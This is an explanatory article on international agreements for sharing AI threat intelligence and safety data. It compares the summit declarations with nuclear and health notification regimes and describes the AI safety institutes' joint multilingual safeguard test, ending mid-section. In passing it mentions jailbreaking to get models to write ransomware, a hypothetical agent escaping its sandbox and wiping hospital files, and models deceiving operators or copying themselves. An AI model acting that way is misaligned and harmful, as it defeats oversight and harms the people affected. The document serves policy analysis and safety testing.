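# International agreements on sharing AI threat intelligence and safety data

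## What governments could share about AI risks, and what an agreement has to settle

In international agreements on sharing AI threat intelligence and safety data, governments promise to tell one another what they know about the dangers of advanced AI. Since 2023 governments have signed a series of declarations and memoranda of this kind, and one treaty. Most of them concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The case for these agreements is that the harm crosses borders more easily than information about it does. A trick that gets a model to write malicious code works from any country with an internet connection, but the company that first notices it is based in one country and answers mainly to one government.

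A promise to cooperate commits a government to much less than a duty to report a particular fact by a set time. Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of what there is to share and who has it. It also helps to know how well older warning systems for reactor accidents and epidemics have worked.

### What there is to share, and who has it

*Threat intelligence* is information about who is misusing or attacking AI systems, how they do it, and which weaknesses they exploit. Suppose a developer finds that forty accounts with the same payment source have been using the same odd phrasing to get its model to write ransomware, which it would normally refuse to do. The account details and the phrasing are threat intelligence, and other developers could use both immediately.

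*Evaluation data* are the tests run on a model, along with their methods and results. If a government laboratory asks an unreleased model three hundred questions about growing a dangerous pathogen, the questions, the marking scheme and the score are all evaluation data. Governments have set up AI safety institutes to do such testing. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

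An *incident report* is an account of a harmful or unauthorised event involving an AI system, sent to someone who was not involved in the event. If an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) got out of its test environment and wiped files on a hospital's server, the developer's letter to a regulator would be an incident report, but an internal memo would not. *Safety data* consists of evaluation data and incident reports.

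The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, distinguishes the continuing exchange of knowledge from formal reports of events. The exchange goes in all directions, needs no particular trigger and depends on trust. Reports go only from a company to an authority, after an event that meets some definition, and usually because the law requires them. An agreement that covers both with one vague clause on "sharing information" will probably serve neither. The brief also treats incident response separately, since an authority that receives a report may have nobody able to act on it.

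In nearly every case a company has the information first, because it runs the servers, keeps the logs and tests the model before outsiders have access. But an AI safety institute has the results of its own tests, a hospital may notice that its files are missing before the developer does, and an intelligence service may learn of a foreign state's plan to steal a model before the developer suspects anything. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for governments and AI companies to share threat intelligence with each other, including classified intelligence from governments. Any agreement between states still faces the problem that the signatories are promising to share information they mostly do not have. They must get it from companies, through legal requirements or voluntary requests, before they can send it abroad.

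### Why holders hold back

Firms have commercial reasons to withhold information. A full description of how someone got past a safeguard also reveals how the safeguard works, and rivals can use pre-release test results to judge a developer's progress. Firms also have legal reasons, since a plaintiff could use a frank written account of an incident against them, and competition authorities look out for regular meetings at which rivals exchange product details. The Frontier Model Forum brief lists regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage and legal liability as the fears that reduce sharing, and adds that uncertainty about what the law allows can have a similar effect. It also warns that firms will tell a forum less about problems if doing so obliges them to report those problems to a regulator.

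The brief's advice (narrow definitions, deadlines that leave time for analysis) calls for some caution because it would suit the Forum's members, which are the companies that a reporting law would bind. But those companies would know what makes their lawyers refuse.

Governments also withhold information because it is classified. A warning that a particular group is about to attack a company may reveal how the intelligence service found out, and the engineer who needs the warning often has no security clearance.

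Apart from any legal obstacles, sharing evaluation data can make a test less useful. Once the questions enter training data, or a developer tunes a model to them, a good score no longer shows much. Testers therefore have reason to share scores but withhold the questions, which other laboratories need to check those scores. Some findings would also help attackers directly. Attackers can use a working method for bypassing a safeguard until the developer fixes the weakness, and thieves who learn that a particular model gives real help with pathogens know which model to steal.

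A legislature could deal with the fear of liability by protecting those who report in good faith, and a competition authority could publish guidance on what rivals may discuss. But legislation cannot make a leaked test useful again, so the only protection is to choose carefully who receives what, and when. Sharing with more recipients is therefore not always better.

At least some people in the field still consider sharing important. Gekker and colleagues drew on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank priorities for AI security. Better systems for sharing information and incidents came second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI systems, and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The sample is small, and some of the paper's authors work for firms that sell security services to AI companies. The authors disclose this and give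 several examples of recommendations that could bring those firms business, but information sharing is not one of the examples.

### Treaties, memoranda and declarations

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, and the parties have a legal duty to carry it out. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which sets out the standard rules, applies to such agreements whatever the parties call them. An agreement's status depends on whether the states meant to bind themselves, and the final clauses usually show this. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), has articles on how a state consents to be bound, how the parties settle disputes, and how a state leaves (by written notice, which takes effect a year later).

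A state that signs a treaty may not be bound by it until later. Afghanistan signed the nuclear convention on the day of its adoption, 26 September 1986, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* page lists no ratification date for it. Algeria signed in 1987 and ratified in 2004.

Rules can also become binding by a less familiar route. The World Health Organization (WHO) can adopt regulations that take effect for every member state that does not reject them by the deadline. WHO adopted its *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) this way, and they now have 197 states parties. The method is quick, but it can leave states under different texts. Eleven states, including the United States, rejected the amendments that WHO's members adopted in 2024.

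A memorandum of understanding is a written arrangement between two governments or agencies. It is usually non-binding and often includes named offices and a list of joint tasks. A declaration states shared views and intentions, typically those of many governments at the end of a summit, and tends to be less specific about who will do what.

A government that breaks a non-binding agreement does not violate international law. Other signatories cannot take it to court or claim reparation, and a new government can drop the agreement without notice. The signatories may still be sincere, and agencies may appoint staff and open channels on the basis of a memorandum. A parliament may also write the same promise into domestic law, where it fully binds companies. A government that breaks its promise can also lose some standing with the other signatories. The form of the document doesn't show how often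 governments keep such promises, so that has to be judged from evidence.

A binding agreement can still contain weak rules. Under Article 3 of the nuclear convention, states "may" notify one another of accidents that fall outside its main definition, but they don't have to. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows the 2024 changes to the health regulations against the old wording. Under the old text, if a state turned down WHO's offer of help and the risk was large enough, WHO "may" tell other states what it knew. The new text uses "should", which is firmer but still not the mandatory "shall".

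### Six questions for any agreement

A *notification duty* is a rule about who must tell whom about an event, and by when. Six questions show whether an agreement contains one, and how much it is worth:

1. What is shared? A list of facts is easier to comply with, and harder to dodge, than "relevant information".
2. What triggers sharing? Somebody has to decide that an event qualifies, and it matters who.
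3. By when? A deadline needs a length and also a moment at which the clock starts.
4. Between whom? This covers the sender, the recipients and the office that picks up the telephone at night.
5. Under what protection? The recipient may have to keep the information secret, or use it only for certain purposes.
6. Who checks? Someone may be able to verify a report, or notice a missing one, and there may or may not be a consequence.

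The same six questions apply to every AI agreement discussed below. Two older regimes are examples of states answering them carefully.

### The nuclear convention

In April 1986 the Soviet Union kept silent about the reactor explosion at Chernobyl until a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. Within five months, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It came into force a month later because it needed the consent of only three states, and Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway consented on the first day.

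The duty to notify applies when an accident at one of the listed kinds of facility or activity, including reactors "wherever located", fuel plants, waste stores and transport, releases radioactive material or is likely to. The release must also have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, and it must be one that could matter for radiological safety in another state. The state where the accident happened judges whether these conditions are met, at least at first. The convention also covers the activities of companies under a state's jurisdiction or control, so the government is responsible for a warning that only the plant's owner may be able to give. This is one way of handling the difficulty described earlier.

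Once the trigger is met, the state must act "forthwith". The IAEA text attaches no number of hours to the word. What it does instead is split the duty in two. The first notice needs only the fact of the accident, its nature, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. A fuller set of facts must follow "promptly", and the convention lists them:

- the time, place and nature of the accident;
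- the facility or activity involved;
- the cause, "assumed or established", and how the accident is likely to develop;
- the character of the release, including its quantity, composition and height;
- weather and water conditions;
- the results of environmental monitoring;
- protective measures outside the site, taken or planned;
- the expected behaviour of the release over time.

The state has to report these facts only as far as it knows them, and must add to them at intervals. The Frontier Model Forum objects that tight deadlines for reporting AI incidents produce unreliable reports when they require a finished analysis of causes. A short deadline for a bare notice avoids this problem because the explanation can come later.

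The notifying state informs the IAEA and, either directly or through the agency, the states that the release may reach. The agency must immediately inform the other states. Every party names a contact point that can be reached at all hours, and the agency keeps the list up to date. Recipients may use the detailed information without restriction unless the sender gave it in confidence.

The convention is weakest on the last question, since it provides for no inspection or periodic review. An affected state can ask for more information, and the accident state must reply promptly "as far as is reasonably practicable". A dispute not settled by negotiation within a year can go to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, but a state may opt out of either procedure when it joins.

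The convention's trigger for notification is clear enough for another Chernobyl, but it leaves a good deal of room for interpretation in smaller accidents. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe measured a cloud of radioactive ruthenium-106. The French radiation-safety institute calculated that it had most likely come from somewhere between the Volga and the Urals. Russia denied that its facilities were the source, and no state notified anyone of an accident. The convention offered no means of establishing whether any state had breached it. There may not have been a breach, because the levels in the rest of Europe were far too low to harm anybody, and a government that admitted the release could have argued that it had no significance for safety abroad.

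### The International Health Regulations

The older health regulations required states to report only three listed diseases, as *Global Public Health Security* recounts. SARS, which spread from China in 2003, was not one of them. Under the revision that took effect in June 2007, the duty to report depends on the nature of an event, whatever its cause, so it covers chemical and radiological events as well as infections. *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* counts this change among the revision's major innovations.

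Annex 2 of the regulations supplies the test. A state asks four questions about an event on its territory:

- Does it do serious harm to people's health?
- Is it out of the ordinary, or did it come as a surprise?
- Could it well cross into other countries?
- Is there a real chance that other governments will limit travel or trade because of it?

A state must notify WHO if the answer to at least two of the questions is yes. *Disseminating information on acute public health events globally* lists four diseases that are always notifiable, regardless of the test: smallpox, wild-type polio, SARS and human influenza of a new subtype.

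*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, a 2012 assessment, found this broad test sensitive, meaning that it rarely misses an event of real international concern, but not specific, since it also flags many events that turn out not to matter. The assessment still defended this bias because a missed outbreak does more harm than a needless report and because states were sending few notifications anyway. It added that the criteria might need tightening if the volume grew. The experience with diseases suggests that too few reports is a likelier problem than too many in the early years of an AI reporting scheme, though the Frontier Model Forum's fear that broad definitions would bury useful reports under useless ones is reasonable.

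The deadline is 24 hours from the state's own assessment of the event. The starting point matters more than the length, because Article 6, which contains the duty to notify, sets no limit on how long an assessment may take. A separate annex on national capacities does call for an ability to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. To close this gap, Russia and Malaysia proposed one version of a 48-hour limit, and India, New Zealand and the United States proposed another, according to a compilation of proposed amendments from WHO (2023). Neither is in the text that WHO's members adopted in 2024.

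Each state reports through a National Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. The UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005* protocol names the UK Health Security Agency as the focal point and says no other British body should write to WHO directly on these matters. The agency drafts the notification with its disease experts and must send it within 24 hours of assessment, but the Department of Health and Social Care has to approve it first.

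The regulations limit how WHO can share what a state reports. WHO may use the information for verification, assessment and assistance, but generally does not release it to other states until certain conditions hold, such as WHO having declared an international emergency or confirmed that the disease has spread across borders. It must also consult the state concerned.

The most useful difference from the nuclear convention is that WHO need not wait for a notification. It can pick up reports from the press, doctors or other governments and ask the state concerned about them. That state then has 24 hours to give a first reply and whatever information it has. States must also, as far as practicable, tell WHO within 24 hours about risks they detect *outside* their territory through imported or exported cases, contaminated goods or disease carriers such as insects. According to WHO (2023), the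 organisation detects about 1,000 relevant signals in an average month and narrows them down to about 35 new events.

A state that breaks the WHO's International Health Regulations runs little risk of formal enforcement. Disputes can go to arbitration only if both states have accepted it in writing. The 2024 amendments added an implementation committee, but its role is to help and consult. The United States and the European Union had wanted a stronger compliance body.

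The record matches this design fairly closely. On 31 December 2019, WHO's monitoring of public postings picked up a pneumonia cluster in Wuhan. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for verification on 1 January and received an answer on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline, but China faced no legal penalty. South Africa's experience points to a different weakness. It reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 promptly in November 2021, and within days Britain, the European Union and the United States had restricted travel from southern Africa. The confidentiality rules protect a state's data for a while but do little to protect its airlines and hotels, which gives health ministers a reason to delay completing the next assessment.

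## The AI summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four summits on AI, in Britain, South Korea, France and India. Each produced at least one joint statement. None of the statements is a treaty, so the strength of a commitment depends largely on its verb. A government that "resolves" to do something announces its own intention. One that "plans" to do it leaves itself more room to change its mind, and one that "encourages" it leaves the work to others. In diplomatic drafting, to "note" or "take note of" a document means to acknowledge that it exists, without approving or rejecting it.

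### Bletchley, November 2023

The British government held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, where twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the United States, the UK, China, Brazil, India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia among those countries. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

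The signatories accept that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that many of the risks are international by nature. They resolve to work together for safe AI through existing forums, intensify their cooperation on the risks of frontier AI, support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, and keep a global dialogue going. A government could do all four by sending people to meetings and paying for research, without telling another government what it had learned about a particular model.

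The declaration's closest clause to information sharing mainly concerns companies. Governments "encourage all relevant actors" to be transparent and accountable about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities. The clause does not specify who should receive this information, and plans are much less informative than results. A developer could comply by publishing how it intends to test a model's hacking skills while keeping every score private. The signatories' agenda for frontier AI also mentions more transparency from developers and tools for safety testing, but only as part of each country's own policies. The declaration does not mention incidents. Its main achievement was that the United States and China signed the same description of the problem.

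On the second day, a smaller group discussed testing, and the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records the outcome. The participants were ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States), the European Union and ten companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Eighteen of the 28 countries that agreed to the declaration are not on this list, including China, India and Brazil.

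The governments in this group recognised their growing role in ensuring that outsiders test frontier models before and after release for dangers to national security and the public. They also said they "will plan" to share the results with other countries where the model will be deployed, "where sharing can be done safely, securely and appropriately".

No other text from the four summits makes a promise about test results as specific as this one. Its rule for choosing recipients is sensible, since a government has most need to know about a model that its own citizens are going to use. Developers sell access over the internet, so the rule, read literally, would cover much of the world, including many countries that were not present. But the document states only a plan to share, with no deadline, and each government decides for itself what is safe and appropriate. The promise covers only the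 outcomes, so a recipient might get a score without the questions needed to check it. The document is also a chair's statement, so it is the British account of what the participants agreed.

The statement gives no reason for China's absence, but a clue is that it calls for governments to work on these tests with "other governments with aligned interests". National security test results can reveal which dangers a country has not yet dealt with. The US and UK could agree with China that such dangers exist and still not want to share the details with it.

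### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, leaders of the ten countries in the Bletchley testing group, plus the European Union, adopted the Seoul Declaration. On the second, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU adopted the longer Seoul Ministerial Statement. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both texts with their signatories. Compared with the original Bletchley list, the ministerial statement lacks China, Brazil and Ireland and adds Mexico and New Zealand. The Independent reported that China took part in the summit talks but did not sign.

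The *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), published by the UK government, contains little about sharing. The leaders "strive" to promote cooperation on safety research and to share best practices between AI safety institutes, and they "note" the safety commitments that companies made at the same summit. Incidents appear only in the annex, a Statement of Intent that prepared the way for the institutes' network. It lists monitoring safety incidents among the steps governments "may" take.

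The Seoul ministers were more definite. Through their AI safety institutes or similar bodies, they "plan to share best practices and evaluation datasets, as appropriate", and to work together on guidelines for safety testing. An evaluation dataset is the test itself, meaning the questions or tasks and usually the expected answers, whereas the Bletchley group had planned to share outcomes. A government that has the dataset can run the test itself, if the developer gives it access to the model, instead of relying on another government's score.

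But sharing a set of questions about growing pathogens with 27 countries is risky, because any of them could leak it. The words "as appropriate" address this worry by letting each institute withhold whatever it likes, but they also make it impossible to say that any institute has broken the promise.

The part of the ministers' statement with the most potential for information sharing is about risk thresholds rather than sharing itself. The ministers planned to work out the thresholds at which a frontier model would pose a severe risk unless someone took precautions. As examples of severe risk, they said a model might give meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving its operators or copying itself without permission. They hoped to have proposals ready for consideration before the next summit, in France.

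An agreed threshold could have supplied the trigger that these texts lack. The health regulations use four questions to decide whether an outbreak is serious enough to report to WHO. Governments could have written a similar rule for AI, requiring any government that holds a test result above the threshold to warn the others. The ministers did not link the thresholds to a duty to warn, and their commitment to the thresholds themselves was weaker than the publicity implied. The UK government's closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, announced that nations had "signed up to developing proposals". The Independent went further and reported that the countries would develop an internationally recognised threshold. The statement itself sets out a plan to collaborate, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration".

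### Paris, February 2025

The Paris summit, which France and India co-chaired on 10 and 11 February 2025, was much larger than Bletchley and had a different purpose. It had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, while Bletchley had room for about 100 people from some 30 countries. The hosts called it an "action" summit, and by action they largely meant adopting AI and investing in it. France announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion.

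The official lists of signatories to the 2025 Paris declaration have 60 names: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The English text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) and the French text, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), list the same 60. Press and think-tank counts vary, and CSIS gives 61. China signed, as did Brazil and Ireland, which had not joined the Seoul ministers' statement.

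The EU's member states approved the text before the Paris summit. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records a unanimous vote on 6 February to endorse an "NBI", apparently short for non-binding instrument.

The statement covers safety in one short paragraph. The signatories commend the summits at Bletchley and Seoul and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They say they will keep addressing the risks that AI poses to the integrity of information and keep working on transparency. The statement does not mention the risk thresholds that ministers had hoped to discuss by this date. It mentions shared knowledge only in connection with energy and jobs, describing an exchange of knowledge meant to encourage investment in sustainable AI and a planned network of observatories to study effects on the labour market. A new platform for public-interest AI,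 with nine founding members, is to support collaboration on transparency and audits, among many other things, but the statement does not include a request for governments or companies to share test results or accounts of incidents.

The United States and the UK did not sign the Paris declaration. Of the 28 original Bletchley countries, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye are also missing from the list of signatories, though their absence got much less attention.

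A British spokesperson told the *Financial Times*, in remarks quoted by CSIS, that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". The prime minister's spokesperson gave Reuters the vaguer reason that Britain signs only what is in its national interest.

The complaint about security was accurate, since the Paris statement does not mention national security and a footnote in the French version limits the whole text to civil uses of AI. The footnote describes this limit as the practice of earlier summits, but the ministers in Seoul had included a paragraph on chemical and biological weapons. The British government was also shifting its own work toward security, and within days of the Paris summit it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

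The UK wanted the text to say more about security, whereas the United States seems to have objected to most of its other content. Reuters reported that the US government gave no immediate explanation. CSIS says that the Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that hasty legislation could kill off AI. He also said that the United States would work with partners but not with authoritarian regimes that use AI for censorship and surveillance.

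The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on the risks of AI, also found the statement too vague and urged countries not to sign it. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits. The refusals by the United States and the UK made no direct difference to information sharing, because the statement contained no clause on it.

### New Delhi, February 2026

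Both countries joined the New Delhi declaration a year later. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The total depends on the date of the count. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives 88 countries and organisations for 21 February, when the text came out a day later than expected. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 91 by 24 February, and a later list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) appears to have about 92 names.

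Judged by membership alone, New Delhi was the most successful of the four summits. The embassy's list includes every original Bletchley country except Nigeria and Türkiye. The United States and the UK endorsed the same declaration as China, Russia, Iran and Cuba.

The declaration commits its endorsers to very little. They "take note" of seven documents and initiatives, from a charter on access to AI resources to a playbook on resilient infrastructure. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety", "risk", "incident" or "frontier". A short passage on secure and trusted AI says that it "remains important" to understand the "potential security aspects", and recognises the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures, and policies that allow innovation.

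This passage also contains the only clause on sharing anything related to testing. The endorsers "recognize the development" of a Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary platform for technical resources, tools, benchmarks and best practices. A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models, so the platform could hold some evaluation data. Everyone is to have access, which is useful for countries with no testing staff. It also makes the platform unsuitable for the material that governments find hardest to share, such as an institute's test questions about pathogens.

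The New Delhi declaration also omits the Paris text's references to inclusivity, gender equality, linguistic diversity, human rights and the United Nations, and refers instead to respect for national sovereignty. It does keep a passage on energy efficiency. The drafters removed most of what Washington had reportedly objected to, whether or not they did so for its benefit.

The UK's return is harder to reconcile with its earlier position. In 2025 it rejected the Paris statement because it had too little on national security and governance, then later endorsed a declaration with even less on both. The objection was fair, but meeting it can't have been a fixed condition for the UK's signature.

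### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support a scientific report, which has become the summits' most durable joint product. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) sets out its mandate, which is to summarise the latest research on what frontier models can do and the risks they pose, and to identify priorities for further study. The report does no new research and makes no policy recommendations. Its supporting countries are those listed in the declaration, plus Mexico.

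The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the work, and provided the secretariat. A group of academics supports him, and governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Rishi Sunak (2023) said that every country there had committed to nominate experts. His model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research.

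The panel has officials and scientists from 30 countries, the EU and the UN, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*. The Independent's *International expert panel for AI Safety report unveiled* lists several of the first members, including Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, Saif Khan, an adviser at the US Department of Commerce, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences whom China nominated. The United States and China therefore both had seats on the panel in 2024, although China stayed out of the Seoul ministers' statement that year.

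The first version, an interim report, came out in time for the Seoul summit. The ministers there noted its publication and, in firmer language than most of their statement, resolved "to work together to advance future evidence-based reports on AI risk". The full report followed a week before the Paris summit, and CSIS says over a hundred people contributed to it. Work on the report therefore continued while safety was losing its place on the summit agenda, although neither the Paris nor the New Delhi text mentions the report.

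The Paris signatories did reaffirm their support for a different body, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In summer 2026 the panel's first report informed a meeting in Geneva to which the UN had invited all 193 member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The UN panel covers many more countries, and the two bodies may compete for the same experts and readers.

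Under its mandate, the International AI Safety Report can pool only research that somebody has already made available, which limits its use for sharing safety data. It cannot include test results that an AI safety institute keeps secret or incidents that a company has described only to its regulator. It also takes months to write, which is far too slow to warn anybody about a new way round a model's safeguards. It can still give governments a common account of the public evidence, which they would need before agreeing on something like the Seoul thresholds.

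### The six questions put to the four texts

The table takes the ministers' statement for Seoul, because it has more signatories than the leaders' declaration and says more about sharing.

| | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Paris statement | New Delhi declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is shared? | Scientific understanding; companies' plans for handling harmful capabilities | Best practices and evaluation datasets | Knowledge about energy and jobs | Tools, benchmarks and best practices |
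| What triggers sharing? | Nothing | Nothing, though ministers hoped to define risk thresholds | Nothing | Nothing |
| By when? | No deadline | No deadline for sharing; threshold proposals hoped for by February 2025 | No deadline | No deadline |
| Between whom? | "All relevant actors", with no recipient named | AI safety institutes and similar bodies | Not specified | Anyone who uses the Trusted AI Commons |
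| Under what protection? | None stated | "As appropriate" | None stated | None, since access is open |
| Who checks? | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

None of the four declarations contains a notification duty, even a non-binding one. The next summit was the closest thing to a check, but none includes a request that signatories report there on what they had shared in the meantime.

If Britain's AI Security Institute found that a model about to go on sale in Kenya gave real help with growing a dangerous pathogen, none of the four texts Kenya endorsed would require Britain to tell Kenya. The Bletchley Declaration calls for no specific action from Britain. Under the Seoul statement, the institute might send its test questions to a Kenyan counterpart if it thought this appropriate, but it could keep the result to itself. Britain did not sign the Paris statement, which would not have helped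 anyway. The New Delhi declaration offers a public platform, where the questions should not be posted. Only the testing statement from Bletchley has a clause under which Britain would plan to tell Kenya the result, and Kenya was not present when governments agreed it.

The United States, the UK and China have all endorsed the same text twice, at Bletchley and in New Delhi. The plans to share test outcomes and evaluation datasets are in two other texts, and China joined neither. Governments normally share test results on weapons and hacking only with states they trust, and none of the summits produced a way to share them more widely. China's participation alone doesn't explain why the texts it endorsed lack such plans, because the hosts in Paris and New Delhi had largely lost interest in the subject anyway. The number of countries doesn't explain the difference either, since the Seoul ministers'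 statement has almost as many signatories as the Bletchley Declaration.

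## The network of AI safety institutes and its joint tests

On 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to bring AI safety institutes together, in a Statement of Intent annexed to the Seoul Declaration. The next day, the ministers at the Seoul summit left the exchange of evaluation datasets to their AI safety institutes. The resulting network has run three joint tests of AI models. Its reports on the tests describe in detail what government laboratories in different countries have shared with one another and how hard it is for them to measure the same thing.

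### The Seoul Statement of Intent

In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders express a "shared intent" to build a common scientific understanding of AI safety. Steps towards this "may include" sharing information about models, including their "capabilities, limitations, and risks as appropriate". They may also include monitoring "AI harms and safety incidents" and, "where appropriate", the "exchange or joint creation" of evaluations and datasets.

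The clause on models is broader than the ministers' plan to share datasets because it covers a model's risks, which test results describe. A finding that a new model could help an amateur make a nerve agent would clearly fall under it. But "as appropriate" is as loose here as in the ministers' statement, and "may" loosens the clause further. The clause on incidents has no qualifier of its own, but a government can monitor incidents without reporting them to anyone.

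The leaders also wanted their cooperation to rest on "openness, transparency, and reciprocity". Reciprocity is hard for most of them, because an institute in a country without a frontier developer probably has few test results that the American and British institutes lack. But it can offer staff who speak other languages, and the joint tests made heavy use of them.

The UK government announced that the agreement had "committed nations to work together to launch an international network", but in the text the leaders only "articulate our shared ambition" to develop one. This time the ambition led to a network within six months.

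### Ten members and a new name

Officials from nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul Statement and were potential members, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), but in September the US government announced that Kenya would take the last place. Both countries are still involved indirectly through the EU.

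China is not a member and had not signed the Seoul Statement. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* called its absence notable because China had attended the Bletchley summit.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) describes the members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety, and promises "a new phase of international cooperation". *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reported that the launch brought more than $11 million for research into AI-generated content. The money did not pay for an exchange of test results.

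In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted the removal of "safety" from the name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* described the change as a "re-focus" that reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It also described public trust in AI as vital to getting people to use it.

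The British and American institutes had already removed "safety" from their own names. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American institute, wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that it takes part in the network to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". An invitation to China looks unlikely while countering authoritarian influence is one of the American aims.

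The ten members stayed the same and nobody withdrew the Seoul Statement, but the description of the work narrowed. In 2024 the signatories had listed models' risks, harms and incidents. The network now describes its task as building recognised approaches to measuring and evaluating the capabilities of advanced AI, and neither of its two progress reports from 2026 mentions incidents. The narrowing began before December 2025. By then the network had run three joint tests, and at least the two it reported on most fully were about method, so the new name fits them better than the old one did.

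### Testing safeguards in ten languages

The network presented its first joint test at the San Francisco launch. The institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a laboratory can run the model without asking the developer for access.

The second test took place in the months up to February 2025 and looked at whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe how the institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts:

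- 251 tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions, a technique known as jailbreaking;
- 148 concerned private or sensitive information;
- 100 each concerned violent crime, non-violent crime and breaches of intellectual property.

Singapore's institute led the work and ran the tests in every language on Moonshot, its open-source testing software. The other institutes helped to translate more than 6,000 prompts, all taken from existing benchmarks. A third model marked each answer as acceptable or not, and then people in the participating institutes marked the answers in their own languages.

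Human evaluators found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili they held only about half the time for at least one of the models. Unexpectedly, both models did worse on privacy in English than in some other languages.

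The average figures overstate the AI judge's reliability. Japan's institute compared it with human reviewers on 400 Japanese prompts. The judge accepted 40 of the 81 answers from one model that the reviewers found unacceptable, and 19 of 30 from the other. It never rejected an answer that the reviewers accepted, so an institute could trust its rejections but not its acceptances. Across the whole exercise, the most common cause of disagreement was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful advice.

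### How far the institutes disagreed

Sharing test results is useful only if a second laboratory would get roughly the same ones. Vij and colleagues provide some evidence on this. Results from repeated runs, three in English and two in Japanese, were consistent enough that the organisers used a single run for the analysis. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin prompts themselves, with the same settings but slightly different computing setups, to see whether the setup affected the results.

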